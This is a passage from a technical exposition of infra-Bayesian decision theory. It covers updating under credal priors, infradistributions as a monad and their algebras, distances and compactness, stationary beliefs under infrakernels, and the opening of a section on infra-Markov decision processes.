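where Z treats each expression in brackets as a function of i. With a single prior, Z is linear and the βᵢ cancel. With a credal prior, the two terms in the numerator may have different worst-case weights.

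The hidden-coin game is an example if we read the coin as the index of the hypothesis. Before rescaling, the bet on a has value 0.6p + 0.5(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.3. Z(βᵢ) is the minimum of 0.2p + 0.5(1 − p), reached at p = 0.6. Cancelling the βᵢ would treat these two priors as the same.

This can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the agent can also choose a sure 0.5 after "not c". The table compares the correct values with the result of cancelling, Z(Pᵢ·hᵢ′(f))/Z(Pᵢ).

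| Option after "not c" | Prior value of the plan | Correct updated value | Value if the βᵢ cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on a | 0.53 | 0.309 | 0.203 |
| Bet on b | 0.64 | 0.471 | 0.542 |
| A sure 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best plan was to take the sure 0.5, and the correct formula gives the same choice. The shortened formula would make the agent switch to the bet on b.

If all the βᵢ are equal, they cancel, because Z is crisp and a constant can be taken out of it. This always happens when g = 0, since every hypothesis assigns the value 0 to the constant function 0. Even then, the numerator and denominator may have different worst-case priors, so the result need not match that of applying Bayes' rule to each prior.

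The updated belief about the hypotheses is also no longer a credal set. In the hidden-coin game with c paying 1, the priors p = 0.3 and p = 0.6 become the a-measures (0.353, 0.515; 0.132) and (0.706, 0.294; 0), written as (mass on heads, mass on tails; offset). An agent that starts with a credal prior therefore needs scales and offsets after one observation, for its weights on the hypotheses as well as its beliefs about outcomes.

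## Infradistributions as a monad

If an agent's hypotheses are themselves infradistributions, its prior over them is a belief about beliefs, which it must collapse into a single belief to value a bet. A monad is a construction in which this collapse always works and obeys three laws. Programmers use monads to describe computations that do more than return a value, such as those that also toss a coin. Through this work, computer scientists came to study functionals very close to infradistributions more than a decade before infra-Bayesianism.

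### The unit and flattening

Probability distributions form a monad. Its *unit* turns an outcome x into the distribution that puts all its probability on x. Its *flattening* turns a distribution over distributions into a single distribution. For example, if half the coins in a bag land heads with probability 0.3 and the other half with probability 0.6, a coin drawn at random and tossed lands heads with probability 0.45.

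For infradistributions, the two operations are

unit(x)(f) = f(x) and flat(Φ)(f) = Φ(h ↦ h(f)).

Here Φ is an infradistribution over infradistributions. For a fixed f, the map h ↦ h(f) is a reward function on the space of infradistributions, and Φ assigns it a value. As with a prior over hypotheses, an even mixture of two hypotheses flattens to their even mixture, and complete ignorance between them flattens to their union.

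The three laws follow by substitution:

1. Being certain of h and then flattening gives back h, because flat(unit(h))(f) = unit(h)(h′ ↦ h′(f)) = h(f).
2. Replacing each outcome x with unit(x) and then flattening also gives back h, because the result values f at h(x ↦ unit(x)(f)) = h(x ↦ f(x)) = h(f).
3. With three levels of belief, it does not matter which two we flatten first. If Ψ is a belief about beliefs about beliefs, flattening the outer levels first gives Ψ(Φ ↦ Φ(h ↦ h(f))). Flattening the inner levels first gives Ψ(Φ ↦ flat(Φ)(f)), which is the same by the definition of flat.

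None of this uses concavity, but we need it to check that flat(Φ) is an infradistribution. For every h, the value at an even mixture of f and g is at least the average of h(f) and h(g). Since Φ is monotone and concave, the same holds for flat(Φ).

### One monad for each well-behaved type

The class of all infradistributions is too large for flattening, because their Lipschitz constants have no common bound. The function h ↦ h(f) may then be unbounded, in which case Φ is not defined on it. Flattening multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the two levels, so it preserves a common bound of 1 but not a larger one.

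The 1-Lipschitz infradistributions on a compact space therefore form a monad, and so do several narrower types. The C-additive type, for instance, passes the test because

flat(Φ)(f + c) = Φ(h ↦ h(f) + c) = flat(Φ)(f) + c.

The crisp type contains two simpler monads, the ordinary distributions and the sharp infradistributions. For the sharp infradistributions, flattening takes the union of a collection of sets.

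### Infrakernels as maps

A category consists of objects and maps between them that one can compose. Here the objects are spaces, and a map from X to Y is an infrakernel. To compose K from X to Y with L from Y to Z, we push each K(x) forward along L, which gives f the value

K(x)(y ↦ L(y)(f)).

The monad laws ensure that composing a kernel with the unit leaves the kernel unchanged, and that the result of composing several kernels does not depend on how they are grouped.

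One can also compose a kernel from X to X with itself repeatedly. Suppose a machine that is on stays on for the next hour with a probability between 0.7 and 0.8, and a machine that is off comes on with probability 0.4. An agent that starts completely ignorant puts the chance that the machine is on in [0.4, 0.8] after one hour and in [0.52, 0.72] after two. The interval converges to [4/7, 2/3].

Appel proved that on a compact space this process always has a limit. For a Markov chain with a single stationary distribution, the limit is that distribution. But the limit can change abruptly with the kernel. If a kernel moves every point of a square towards the centre, however slightly, the limit is certainty that the point is at the centre, whereas if it leaves every point in place, the limit is complete ignorance.

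### Why the order of draws matters

*Sheaf Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (2026) describes two properties that ordinary probability monads share. A monad is *commutative* if one can swap two unrelated steps of a program, and *affine* if one can delete a step whose result nobody uses.

| Monad | Swap unrelated draws | Delete unused draws |
|---|---|---|
| Probability distributions | Yes | Yes |
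| Sharp | Yes | Yes |
| Crisp | No | Yes |
| C-additive | No | Yes |
| 1-Lipschitz, any bounded rewards | No | No |

An unused draw from K can be deleted only if K(x)(c) = c for every constant c, which is also the condition for a semidirect product to project back to its first factor. Swapping the order of two draws can change the result even for crisp beliefs. In the earlier example of the fair coin and the unknown bit, a bet that they match is worth 0 if the coin comes first and 0.5 if the bit does.

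No cleverer definition of flattening could avoid this. Write t ∧ u for complete ignorance between t and u, and avg(t, u) for an even mixture. If unrelated draws commuted, we could choose and then mix, or mix and then choose, so

t ∧ u = avg(t ∧ u, u ∧ t) = avg(t, u) ∧ avg(u, t) = avg(t, u).

If convex sets of distributions formed a commutative monad, complete ignorance would be the same as a fair coin. Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) give this derivation in *Compositional imprecise probability*, crediting it to earlier work, and point out that such sets therefore cannot form a commutative monad. This appears to contradict a lemma published in 2008.

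They also show the problem in a short program. It tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from an urn about which nothing is known. The ball determines whether the result is red or green after heads, and red or blue after tails. A second program is the same but uses a separate urn for each side of the coin. Suppose red pays 0, green pays 10 and blue pays −10. With one urn, the expected reward is always 0, because green and blue are equally likely whatever the urn contains. With two urns, it can be as low as −5, if the first always gives red and the second always gives blue.

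Suppose we may swap unrelated draws, add or delete unused ones, and move a draw to the front of an "if" when both branches begin with it. We can then turn the first program into the second. We move the urn draw after the toss, so that each branch has its own copy, rename one copy, add an unused draw to each branch, and move both draws back to the front. A theory that allows all these steps must give the two programs the same value. Infradistributions do not allow the swap, and they give the two programs different values.

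### Algebras: spaces where beliefs have a value

An algebra for a monad is a space with a rule that turns every belief about its points into a single point, consistently with the unit and flattening. The interval [0, 1] is an algebra for the monad of probability distributions because every distribution on it has a mean, but a space of two separate points is not, because it has no point halfway between them.

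Appel worked out the algebras for inframeasures with rewards in [0, 1] and λ + b at most 1, the class whose a-measures we can read as probability distributions over X and two extra outcomes. Computer scientists use a similar device with one extra outcome. *Operator Algebras in Quantum Computation* (2015), for instance, treats missing probability as the chance that a system deadlocks. Appel's theorem says that a compact metrizable space is an algebra exactly when it meets four conditions:

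1. Every probability distribution on the space has an average, which depends continuously on the distribution.
2. Every nonempty compact set of points has a greatest lower bound, which depends continuously on the set.
3. The space has a highest point.
4. Averaging sets and then taking the lower bound gives the same point as taking the lower bounds and then averaging. To average two sets, we average every member of one with every member of the other.

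We average the points under each a-measure in an inframeasure, with weight b on the highest point and 1 − λ − b on the lowest. The inframeasure's point is the greatest lower bound of these averages.

The interval [0, 1] satisfies the conditions, with the ordinary mean, the minimum, and 1 as the highest point. For the fourth condition, take the sets {0.2, 0.8} and {0.5, 0.6}. Their even average is {0.35, 0.4, 0.65, 0.7}, whose minimum is 0.35. The average of the two minima is also (0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.35. The two values always agree because the smallest average comes from averaging the smallest member of each set.

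A different order on the same interval fails. Let 0.5 be the lowest point, with points rising towards both ends. Then 0 and 1 are both maximal, so there is no highest point. The fourth condition fails too. The greatest lower bound of 0 and 1 is 0.5, and mixing that evenly with 0 gives 0.25. If we first mix 0 and 1 each evenly with 0, we get 0 and 0.5, whose greatest lower bound is 0.5.

The inframeasures on X form an algebra in which lower bounds are unions. A general fact about monads then implies that each continuous reward function f from X to [0, 1] extends in exactly one way to a map from inframeasures to [0, 1] that preserves averages, lower bounds, the highest point and the lowest point. That map is h ↦ h(f). It is pessimistic because it preserves lower bounds, so the value it assigns to complete ignorance between two beliefs is the lower of their two values.

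### Inframeasures on the empty set

There are no infradistributions on an empty set of outcomes. The expectation functional of an infradistribution must give the constant functions 0 and 1 different values, but these are the same function when there are no outcomes. Crisp infradistributions are also ruled out because no probability distribution exists on the empty set.

Inframeasures need no normalisation, so in Appel's class they exist on the empty set. The empty set has exactly one reward function, and an inframeasure assigns it a number between 0 and 1. In set form, a-measures on the empty set have zero mass, so only their offsets remain. The space of inframeasures on the empty set is therefore [0, 1], which gives another way to see that [0, 1] is an algebra.

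Reward functions are also morphisms in this category, because an infrakernel f from X to the empty set assigns a number in [0, 1] to each x. A belief h about X is an infrakernel from a one-point space to X. Composing h with f gives an infrakernel from the one-point space to the empty set, which is the single number h(f), the worst-case expectation of f.

### Sets and probabilities in programming

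Computer scientists call a choice without probabilities *non-deterministic* and describe it by the set of possible results. To combine the monad of sets with the monad of distributions, one would like a *distributive law*, a rule that turns distributions over sets into sets of distributions and respects the units and flattenings of both monads. According to *noDice* (2026), Varacca and Winskel showed in 2006 that no such law exists.

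The natural candidate picks one member from each set and averages the picks. If the set {heads, tails} has probability 1, the law requires the result to contain only certain heads and certain tails. But we can also split that probability in half, pick heads for one half and tails for the other, and get a fair coin. Requiring the sets of distributions to be convex removes the conflict, because a convex set that contains certain heads and certain tails also contains the fair coin.

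Goubault-Larrecq (2024), in *Weak Distributive Laws between Monads of Continuous Valuations and of Non-Deterministic Choice*, makes this precise by dropping the one condition that fails, which concerns the unit of the probability monad. The combined monad is the monad of superlinear previsions, which he introduced in 2007. Like Walley's coherent lower previsions, these functionals F satisfy F(af) = aF(f) for a > 0 and F(f + g) ≥ F(f) + F(g). The normalised ones also satisfy F(1 + f) = 1 + F(f), which makes them the counterpart of crisp infradistributions, and the formulas for the unit and flattening are the ones given above. Goubault-Larrecq (2025), in *Distributing Retractions, Weak Distributive Laws and Applications to Monads of Hyperspaces*, gives a shorter derivation of the same monad and describes its algebras. Keimel and Plotkin (2016), in *Mixed powerdomains for probability and nondeterminism*,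 also work with convex sets in domain theory.

Appel observed in 2021 that inframeasures form a monad, as Filan had conjectured. The result was therefore already known for crisp infradistributions. Superlinear previsions have no offsets, since F(0) = 0, so they do not cover the monads with offsets.

### Beliefs about any type of data

In 2021, Appel aimed to represent uncertainty about any type of data in a programming language, including types defined in terms of themselves. For example, an infinite string of bits is a bit followed by another infinite string of bits. Domain theory can solve such definitions within certain classes of domains if each operation in the definition, applied to domains in the class, produces another domain in the class.

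The space of probability distributions over a domain in one of these classes tends to fall outside the class. Whether any suitable class of continuous domains is closed under this construction was an open question, known as the Jung–Tix problem. The best-behaved domains resemble lattices, but two probability distributions usually have no greatest lower bound among the distributions. Two inframeasures do have a greatest lower bound, which is their union.

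Appel proved that the space of 1-Lipschitz inframeasures over a bounded-complete domain with a countable basis is again a domain of this kind. The same is true of the crisp, C-additive and cohomogeneous types. One can therefore define a type of belief about the next observation and a further belief of the same type. The limit on the Lipschitz constant ensures that infinitely many beliefs have a union.

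### Naming the unknowns

Liell-Cock and Staton recover commutativity by giving each unknown a name. A program with a set A of named yes-no unknowns becomes a function that assigns a probability distribution to each setting of the unknowns. Two draws share an urn exactly when they have the same name. Programs with no names in common can run in either order with the same result. The construction is a *graded* monad, meaning that it keeps track of the names each program uses. They prove that it always gives a credal set at most as large as the one from composing kernels into convex sets. They also prove that any further simplification would either equate programs that have different credal sets or lose the rules for rearranging programs.

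Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, turn this into a small language, IMP, whose compiler rejects a program that combines two parts with the same name. In one of their examples, a robot crosses a road in two separately named moves, each of which succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The last column below gives the result of composing infrakernels instead.

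| Robot's final position | Chance with named unknowns | Chance with infrakernels |
|---|---|---|
| Starting side | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Middle of the road | 0.18 to 0.48 | 0.15 to 0.60 |
| Far side | 0.36 to 0.81 | 0.36 to 0.81 |

In IMP, the second move has the same chance of success wherever the robot is, whereas an infrakernel lets that chance depend on the robot's position. The robot can then be most likely to succeed from the starting side and least likely from the middle, which raises the chance of ending in the middle to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60. IMP's narrower range is right if the unknown is fixed in advance. The infrakernel's wider range is safer if the environment can react to what has happened, so an agent that may face a predictor like Omega needs it.

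The named construction covers only finite sets of outcomes, and the 2024 paper leaves programs with an unlimited number of unknowns to future work. The construction also has no scales or offsets, which matters once a program makes an observation. In another IMP example, a family has two children, one a boy with probability 0.5 and the other a boy with unknown probability. Given that at least one is a boy, IMP puts the probability that both are boys between 0 and 0.5. It gets this range by conditioning on the observation separately in each setting of the unknown. The observation had probability 1 in one setting and 0.5 in the other, and IMP divides these numbers out. This is full Bayesian updating, the rule that made the agent in the three-outcome game abandon its own plan.

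## Distances, convergence and compactness

An agent that stores the range [0.3, 0.6] for a coin's probability of heads as [0.301, 0.6] has barely changed its hypothesis. A distance between infradistributions measures the size of such a change. It also determines which sequences of hypotheses converge, which kernels are continuous, and whether a finite list of hypotheses can approximate an infinite class.

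### Two distances from 2020

The simplest distance compares the values that two infradistributions give the same reward function, relative to the size of the rewards:

the supremum over f of |h(f) − h′(f)| / ‖f‖,

where ‖f‖ is the largest absolute reward. Take two coins whose chances of heads lie in [0.3, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.5]. A reward of −1 on heads and 1 on tails is worth −0.2 for the first and 0 for the second, and no other reward function gives a larger ratio, so the distance is 0.2.

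For single probability distributions, this is twice the total variation distance, and it has the same drawback. The point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on all stay at distance 2 from the point mass at 1, even though the points approach 1.

Kosoy and Appel's infra-Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance gives less weight to reward functions that change quickly:

d(h, h′) = the supremum over f of |h(f) − h′(f)| / max(1, Li(f), ‖f‖).

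Here f ranges over the bounded Lipschitz functions, and Li(f) is the Lipschitz constant of f. The rewards f(0.9) and f(1) differ by at most 0.1 × Li(f), so certainty of the point 0.9 is at distance 0.1 from certainty of the point 1, and the sequence converges.

Under a single distribution, doubling f doubles its expected value, so we only need to consider functions with rewards between −1 and 1 and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. This gives the ordinary Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance. Infradistributions don't always scale this way, so we also have to consider large rewards. For example, the one-outcome functionals r and min(r, ½r + ½) differ only for rewards above 1, where the difference is (r − 1)/2. To get the distance, we divide this difference by r. The ratio approaches ½ as r grows, so the distance is ½.

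### The same distance between sets

The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the smallest r such that every point of each set lies within r of the other set. For sets of a-measures, the distance between two points is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance between their measures plus the absolute difference between their offsets.

*LBIT Proofs 6* shows that d(h, h′) is at least the Hausdorff distance between H and H′ and at most twice that distance. In fact, the two distances are equal. Suppose (m, b) and (m′, b′) are r apart, and let N = max(1, Li(f), ‖f‖). Then m(f) and m′(f) differ by at most N times the distance between the measures. Since N is at least 1, m(f) + b and m′(f) + b′ differ by at most N·r, so the factor of 2 is unnecessary. In the one-outcome example, the point (½, ½) belongs to only one of the sets, and the nearest point of the other is (1, ½), at distance ½.

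The set form makes it easier to prove that the space of infradistributions is complete under this distance, meaning that every Cauchy sequence converges to an infradistribution. Hausdorff limits preserve closedness, convexity and upper completeness, and the remaining conditions are checked one by one.

Convergence of each value separately does not guarantee this. For example, let the nth belief be complete ignorance among the integers from 1 to n. The value of each f converges to the infimum of f. This limit is complete ignorance about all the positive integers, which the December definition excludes. The beliefs never get close to one another in the distance, because certainty of n + 1 is at distance at least 1 from every distribution on the first n integers.

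The distance between two infradistributions depends on the metric we choose for outcomes. On [0, 1], certainty that the outcome is 1/n is at distance 1/n from certainty that it is 0 if we use |x − y|, and at distance 1/√n if we use |√x − √y|. Both distances shrink to 0 as n grows. *LBIT Proofs 6* proves that any two complete metrics that describe the same Polish space make the same sequences of infradistributions converge. The proof removes the part of each set above a maximum offset, which leaves a compact set. Hausdorff convergence of compact sets depends only on which points converge to which, not on the metric.

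*LBIT Proofs 7*, the next appendix to the December 2020 sequel, completes the proof that the infradistributions on a Polish space themselves form a Polish space. It constructs a countable dense subset by taking a countable dense list of a-measures and using every finite selection from it that generates a normalised set. Any infradistribution can therefore be approximated by one generated from finitely many a-measures. The result also allows an agent to hold infradistributions over its own hypotheses.

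For example, the entropic functional −ln E[exp(−f)] for a fair coin has a minimal point for every chance of heads. Suppose we keep only the chances 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with their penalties 0.693, 0.131, 0, 0.131 and 0.693. A bet on heads is then worth 0.381 instead of 0.380. If the two sides of the coin are at distance 1, the infradistribution generated by these five points is at distance 0.045 from the original. The approximation is worst for a reward function that is about 2.25 on one side and 0 on the other. Its value is 0.693 under the approximation instead of 0.593.

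Kosoy and Appel also describe the same topology without any metric, by adapting the Vietoris topology on compact sets. To specify a neighbourhood, we choose finitely many open sets of a-measures, each with a limit on its offsets. An infradistribution belongs to the neighbourhood if it meets three conditions:

1. It has a point in each of the open sets.
2. Each of its points lies in one of them or directly above one, with the same measure and a higher offset.
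3. Every measure in the closure of its set of measures also appears in one of the open sets.

The last condition prevents the set from getting arbitrarily close to the edge of the neighbourhood as its offsets increase.

### Values can converge when the distance does not

If a sequence converges in the 2020 distance, the value of every bounded continuous reward function converges too, even if the function is not Lipschitz. The converse is false. Let there be two outcomes, 0 and 1, at distance 1 from each other, and let

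hₙ(f) = min(f(1), f(0) + n).

As a set, hₙ contains certainty of outcome 1, certainty of outcome 0 with a bonus of n, and their mixtures. For any fixed f, hₙ(f) = f(1) once n exceeds f(1) − f(0), so hₙ(f) converges to h(f), where h is certainty of outcome 1.

But for each n we can choose a reward function large enough to overcome the bonus. If f is −2n at 0 and 0 at 1, then hₙ(f) = −n while h(f) = 0. Both ‖f‖ and Li(f) are 2n, so the ratio is ½. Replacing −2n with −100n raises the ratio to 0.99, and larger multiples of n bring it as close to 1 as we like, so the distance between hₙ and h is exactly 1 for every n.

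### Which collections are compact

A collection of infradistributions is precompact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to some infradistribution, which need not belong to the collection. By a theorem of Kosoy and Appel, a collection is precompact in the 2020 distance exactly when it meets three conditions:

1. A single bound applies to all the scales λ.
2. For every ε, a single compact set of outcomes is an ε-almost-support for every infradistribution in the collection.
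3. The offsets are uniformly controlled, which Kosoy and Appel call b-uniformity. For every ε, there is a cap on the offsets such that deleting all points above the cap, and then completing the set again, moves no infradistribution in the collection by more than ε.

Each of the following sequences violates one condition and meets the other two. None of them has a convergent subsequence.

| Sequence | Condition it violates |
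|---|---|
| One outcome, with value r for rewards r ≥ 0 and nr for r < 0 | Bounded scales |
| Certainty of the integer n | Shared almost-supports |
| hₙ(f) = min(f(1), f(0) + n) | Controlled offsets |

In the last row, if the offsets are capped at b, only points that give outcome 0 a probability of at most b/n remain. Removing the other points changes hₙ by 1 − b/n, which approaches 1 as n grows, for any fixed b.

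The conditions also determine which types form compact spaces when X is compact. The second condition then always holds, because X itself is a support. Crisp, sharp and cohomogeneous infradistributions have scales and offsets of at most 1, so they meet the other two conditions. *LBIT Proofs 6* shows that limits stay within each of these three types, so all three spaces are compact. Homogeneous infradistributions can have arbitrarily large scales, as in the first row of the table, and C-additive and 1-Lipschitz ones can have arbitrarily large offsets, as in the last row, so these types do not form compact spaces.

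Compactness lets a finite list of hypotheses cover an infinite class to any desired accuracy. For a coin, every credal set is an interval of probabilities of heads. There are 66 intervals whose endpoints are multiples of 0.1 (including single points), and every credal set is within 0.05 of one of them.

### Why Appel replaced the 2020 account

Kosoy and Appel wanted infrakernels to be the same thing as bounded continuous maps into the space of infradistributions. With the 2020 distance this was almost true. *LBIT Proofs 7* shows that a map K is bounded and continuous exactly when it is an infrakernel and, for each compact set of inputs, the offsets of the K(x) are uniformly controlled. Not every infrakernel meets the second condition. For instance, let K(1/n) = hₙ and K(0) be certainty of outcome 1. This K is an infrakernel, but the distance between K(1/n) and K(0) is always 1, so it is not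 continuous.

Kosoy and Appel considered adding the requirement to the definition. Appel already suspected that a different metric would make it unnecessary, but he expected other conditions to become more complicated. In 2022, while repairing the duality theorem, he found that they became simpler. He now thinks the 2020 results about distances are correct but use the wrong topology.

The sequence hₙ illustrates the point. An agent whose rewards lie between −5 and 5 can't distinguish hₙ from certainty of outcome 1 once n is at least 10. The 2020 distance keeps the two apart only because it gives full weight to reward functions far larger than any fixed bound. Appel's 2022 distance squares the norm:

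the supremum over f of |h(f) − h′(f)| / max(1, Li(f), ‖f‖²).

Any power above 1 would work. For n ≥ 2, the worst reward function for hₙ is now −n at outcome 0 and n at outcome 1. Its value is 0 under hₙ and n under the limit. Dividing the difference by n² gives a distance of 1/n, so hₙ converges.

The new distance is never greater than the old one, because squaring the norm increases the denominator or leaves it unchanged. The two distances are equal for homogeneous infradistributions, which include all credal sets, so the revision affects only hypotheses with offsets. For these infradistributions, dividing f by max(1, Li(f), ‖f‖) doesn't change the 2020 ratio and gives a function with norm at most 1, for which squaring makes no difference.

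### Four descriptions of the same convergence

The 2022 definition requires an inframeasure to be a concave, monotone functional with scales of at most 1 and a nonnegative value for the constant 0. The functional must also be continuous in the strict topology on test functions, the topology that the December 2020 proof of the duality should have used. Appel also admits the contradiction ⊥, which has an empty set of a-measures and now gives every reward function the value ∞. With ⊥ included, any two inframeasures have an intersection, even if they are incompatible.

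For a limit ψ other than ⊥, Appel proved that four ways of saying that ψₙ converges to ψ are equivalent:

1. Whenever fₙ converges strictly to f, ψₙ(fₙ) converges to ψ(f).
2. On every compact set of test functions, ψₙ converges uniformly to ψ.
3. ψₙ converges to ψ in the compact-open topology, the usual topology on a space of continuous functions. Its basic neighbourhoods consist of the ψ that send a given compact set of test functions into a given open set of numbers.
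4. The 2022 distance between ψₙ and ψ shrinks to 0.

For ψ = ⊥, the fourth condition becomes that ψₙ(0) grows to infinity.

By the first description, the new distance is the natural one because it makes the value of a reward function change continuously when the belief and the rewards change together. In the example, if all the fₙ lie between −B and B, then hₙ(fₙ) = fₙ(1) for n ≥ 2B, and fₙ(1) converges to f(1).

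If X is compact, ψₙ converges to ψ whenever the value of each test function f under ψₙ converges to its value under ψ. The scales are at most 1, so two test functions that differ by at most ε have values within ε under every ψₙ. For any compact set of test functions and any ε > 0, there are finitely many test functions such that every function in the set is within ε of one of them. Convergence at these finitely many functions for each ε gives uniform convergence on the whole set, which is the second description.

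The inframeasures on a Polish space X form a Polish space, which is compact if X is. To characterise compact collections in general, Appel proved an analogue of Prokhorov's theorem. Prokhorov's theorem says that a closed collection of probability distributions is compact exactly when, for every ε, some compact set has probability at least 1 − ε under every distribution in the collection. In Appel's version, a closed collection of inframeasures whose values for the constant 0 are bounded is compact exactly when, for every ε and every bound on the rewards, one compact set is an almost-support for all of them, with no separate condition on offsets.

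The table compares the two accounts for infradistributions on a compact X. The types in the second row become compact because limits preserve normalisation and the defining identities.

| Type | 2020 distance | 2022 topology |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp, crisp, cohomogeneous | Compact | Compact |
| C-additive, 1-Lipschitz | Not compact | Compact |
| Homogeneous | Not compact | Outside the definition if a scale exceeds 1 |

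Under the 2022 definition, infrakernels are exactly the bounded continuous maps. Appel proved that K is bounded and continuous if and only if it is bounded, K(xₙ)(f) converges to K(x)(f) whenever xₙ converges to x, and the K(x) have shared almost-supports on each compact set of inputs. This definition is slightly more permissive than the December 2020 one because the almost-supports may depend on the size of the rewards. For example, the kernel K(1/n)(f) = min(f(1), f(n) + n), with K(0)(f) = f(1), failed the 2020 conditions but is an infrakernel in the 2022 sense. For rewards between −B and B, f(n) + n can be less than f(1) only when n < 2B.

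For agents whose rewards are limited to [0, 1], the four descriptions are still equivalent, and compactness over a compact X still holds. But Appel could not show that the inframeasures on a general Polish space still form a Polish space, except for the cohomogeneous type, and his version of Prokhorov's theorem covers only unrestricted rewards. He published the 2022 results without their 115 pages of proofs, which he offered to send on request.

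### The one-sided topology

The relaxed infrakernels of April 2021 need only be lower semicontinuous, so they may not be continuous in the 2022 topology. Appel found that they are continuous in a weaker topology, the Scott topology from domain theory. It is defined like the compact-open topology, except that the open sets of numbers must have the form "everything above a". A neighbourhood of ψ therefore limits how far values may fall below those of ψ, but not how far they may rise above them.

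The matching distance is also one-sided. It measures how far φ falls short of ψ:

the supremum over f of max(ψ(f) − φ(f), 0) / max(1, Li(f), ‖f‖²).

The earlier kernel K gives certainty of heads for x > 0 and complete ignorance about the coin for x = 0. Certainty of heads never gives a lower value than complete ignorance, so K(x) never falls short of K(0) and K is continuous in the Scott topology. But K(0) falls short of K(x) by 1, so the two-sided distance does not shrink as x approaches 0, and K is not continuous in the other topology. If we exchange the two beliefs, K is continuous in neither topology.

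A map K is continuous in the Scott topology exactly when its values are lower semicontinuous and its beliefs, excluding any that value the constant 0 above a chosen bound, have shared almost-supports on compact sets of inputs. Given these almost-supports, K is continuous exactly when its graph is closed, meaning that the pairs of an input x and an a-measure in K(x) form a closed set. Appel used this closedness when he enlarged a credal set to one that has conditional beliefs.

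The Scott topology thus contains half the information in the two-sided topology. Appel is more than 95% sure that adding its mirror image, which limits how far values may rise, would recover the two-sided topology, but he did not prove it.

### Stationary beliefs

Suppose a system is in state 0 or state 1. From state 0, it moves to state 1 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. From state 1, it stays there with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. If the agent's current probability for state 1 lies in [l, u], its probability for state 1 after one step lies in

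[0.2 + 0.3l, 0.4 + 0.2u].

The lower end combines the lowest starting probability with the lowest transition probabilities, and the upper end combines the highest of each. The table shows two agents, one that begins completely ignorant and one that begins certain of state 0.

| Steps | Starting from complete ignorance | Starting from certainty of state 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 1] | 0 |
| 1 | [0.2, 0.6] | [0.2, 0.4] |
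| 2 | [0.26, 0.52] | [0.26, 0.48] |
| 3 | [0.278, 0.504] | [0.278, 0.496] |
| 4 | [0.283, 0.501] | [0.283, 0.499] |

Both converge to the stationary belief [2/7, 1/2], which another step leaves unchanged. Its endpoints are the long-run probabilities of state 1 in two ordinary Markov chains. In the first chain, the probability of being in state 1 at the next step is 0.2 from the other state and 0.5 from state 1, so the long-run probability is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 2/7. In the second, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, so it is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.4) = 1/2.

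A theorem in the December 2020 sequel guarantees such convergence. Let K be a crisp infrakernel from X to X, where the metric on X never exceeds 1. Suppose that, for some c < 1 and all x and x′, the Hausdorff distance between the credal sets K(x) and K(x′) is at most c times the distance between x and x′. Then K has exactly one stationary crisp infradistribution, and applying K repeatedly to any crisp infradistribution converges to it.

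In the example, the two states are at distance 1, and their credal sets are the intervals [0.2, 0.4] and [0.5, 0.6]. The point in either interval farthest from the other interval is 0.2, which is 0.3 from 0.5, so c = 0.3. Each step therefore multiplies the distance to the stationary belief by at most 0.3.

*LBIT Proofs 7* derives the theorem from the Banach fixed-point theorem, according to which a map that shrinks all distances in a complete space by a fixed factor has exactly one fixed point. The main step is to show that K shrinks the distance between any two credal sets by the factor c.

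To see why, take a distribution μ in the first set and the nearest distribution μ′ in the second. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance between them is the smallest possible total of amount moved times distance moved when turning μ into μ′ by moving probability. For the next step, the first agent's worst case has a distribution from K(x) at each x. For probability that moves from x to x′, we can pick a distribution from K(x′) within c times the distance between x and x′ of the one from K(x). Averaging these choices at each x′ gives a next-step distribution for the second agent, which differs from the first agent's by at most c times the distance between μ and μ′. The technical difficulty is making the choices measurable in x and x′, so that they can be averaged.

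The theorem also applies to spaces that are not compact. Suppose that from any positive integer n, the system returns to 1 with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 and otherwise moves to n + 1. Let the distance between any two different integers be 1. The system moves to 1 with probability at least 0.1 from every integer, so c = 0.9. In the stationary belief, the system is above k exactly when it has not returned to 1 in the last k steps, which has a probability between 0.7ᵏ and 0.9ᵏ.

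Contraction fails for a system that always switches between state 0 and state 1. The credal set for state 0 gives state 1 probability 1, and the credal set for state 1 gives state 0 probability 1, so c would have to be 1. An agent that starts certain of state 0 becomes certain of state 1, then of state 0 again, and never settles. The system also has more than one stationary belief, because switching leaves every interval of probabilities centred on one half unchanged.

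Appel's theorem shows that on a compact space, repeatedly applying a lower semicontinuous K to complete ignorance has a limit, even if K is not a contraction. Complete ignorance is the largest possible belief, so applying K can only shrink it or leave it unchanged. K also preserves the order of beliefs, so each further application gives a belief no larger than the one before. The intersection of these beliefs is stationary. It contains every other stationary belief, because each one is contained in complete ignorance, and applying K to both preserves the containment while leaving the stationary belief unchanged. For the switching system, the intersection is complete ignorance. The theorem is a case of Kleene's fixed-point theorem, which computer scientists use to give meaning to recursive programs.

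The intersection can be empty if K has offsets. For example, if every step adds a guaranteed reward of 0.1, the value of the constant 0 grows without limit, and the result is ⊥.

This limiting belief depends on K continuously only in the one-sided sense. When a sequence of kernels reaches its limit, the value of a reward function under the belief can drop suddenly but cannot jump up. A drop can occur, for example, when the kernels move points towards the centre of a square ever more slowly and the limit kernel leaves them still. The value cannot jump up because, for any fixed number of steps, the values under the kernels in the sequence do not end up below the value under the limit kernel, and further steps from complete ignorance can only raise them.

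## How learning theory uses these objects

The two-state system in the previous section gives no reward, and the agent cannot influence it. In reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state at each step, takes an action and receives a reward, and then the state changes. A hypothesis must predict that change. An infra-Markov decision process (infra-MDP) does this with credal sets. It consists of:

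- a finite set of states, with a starting state, and a finite set of actions;
- a crisp infrakernel K, which assigns to each state s and action a a credal set K(s, a) of distributions over the next state;
- a reward r(s, a) for each state and action;
- a discount factor γ below 1, so that a reward n steps away counts for γⁿ times its size.

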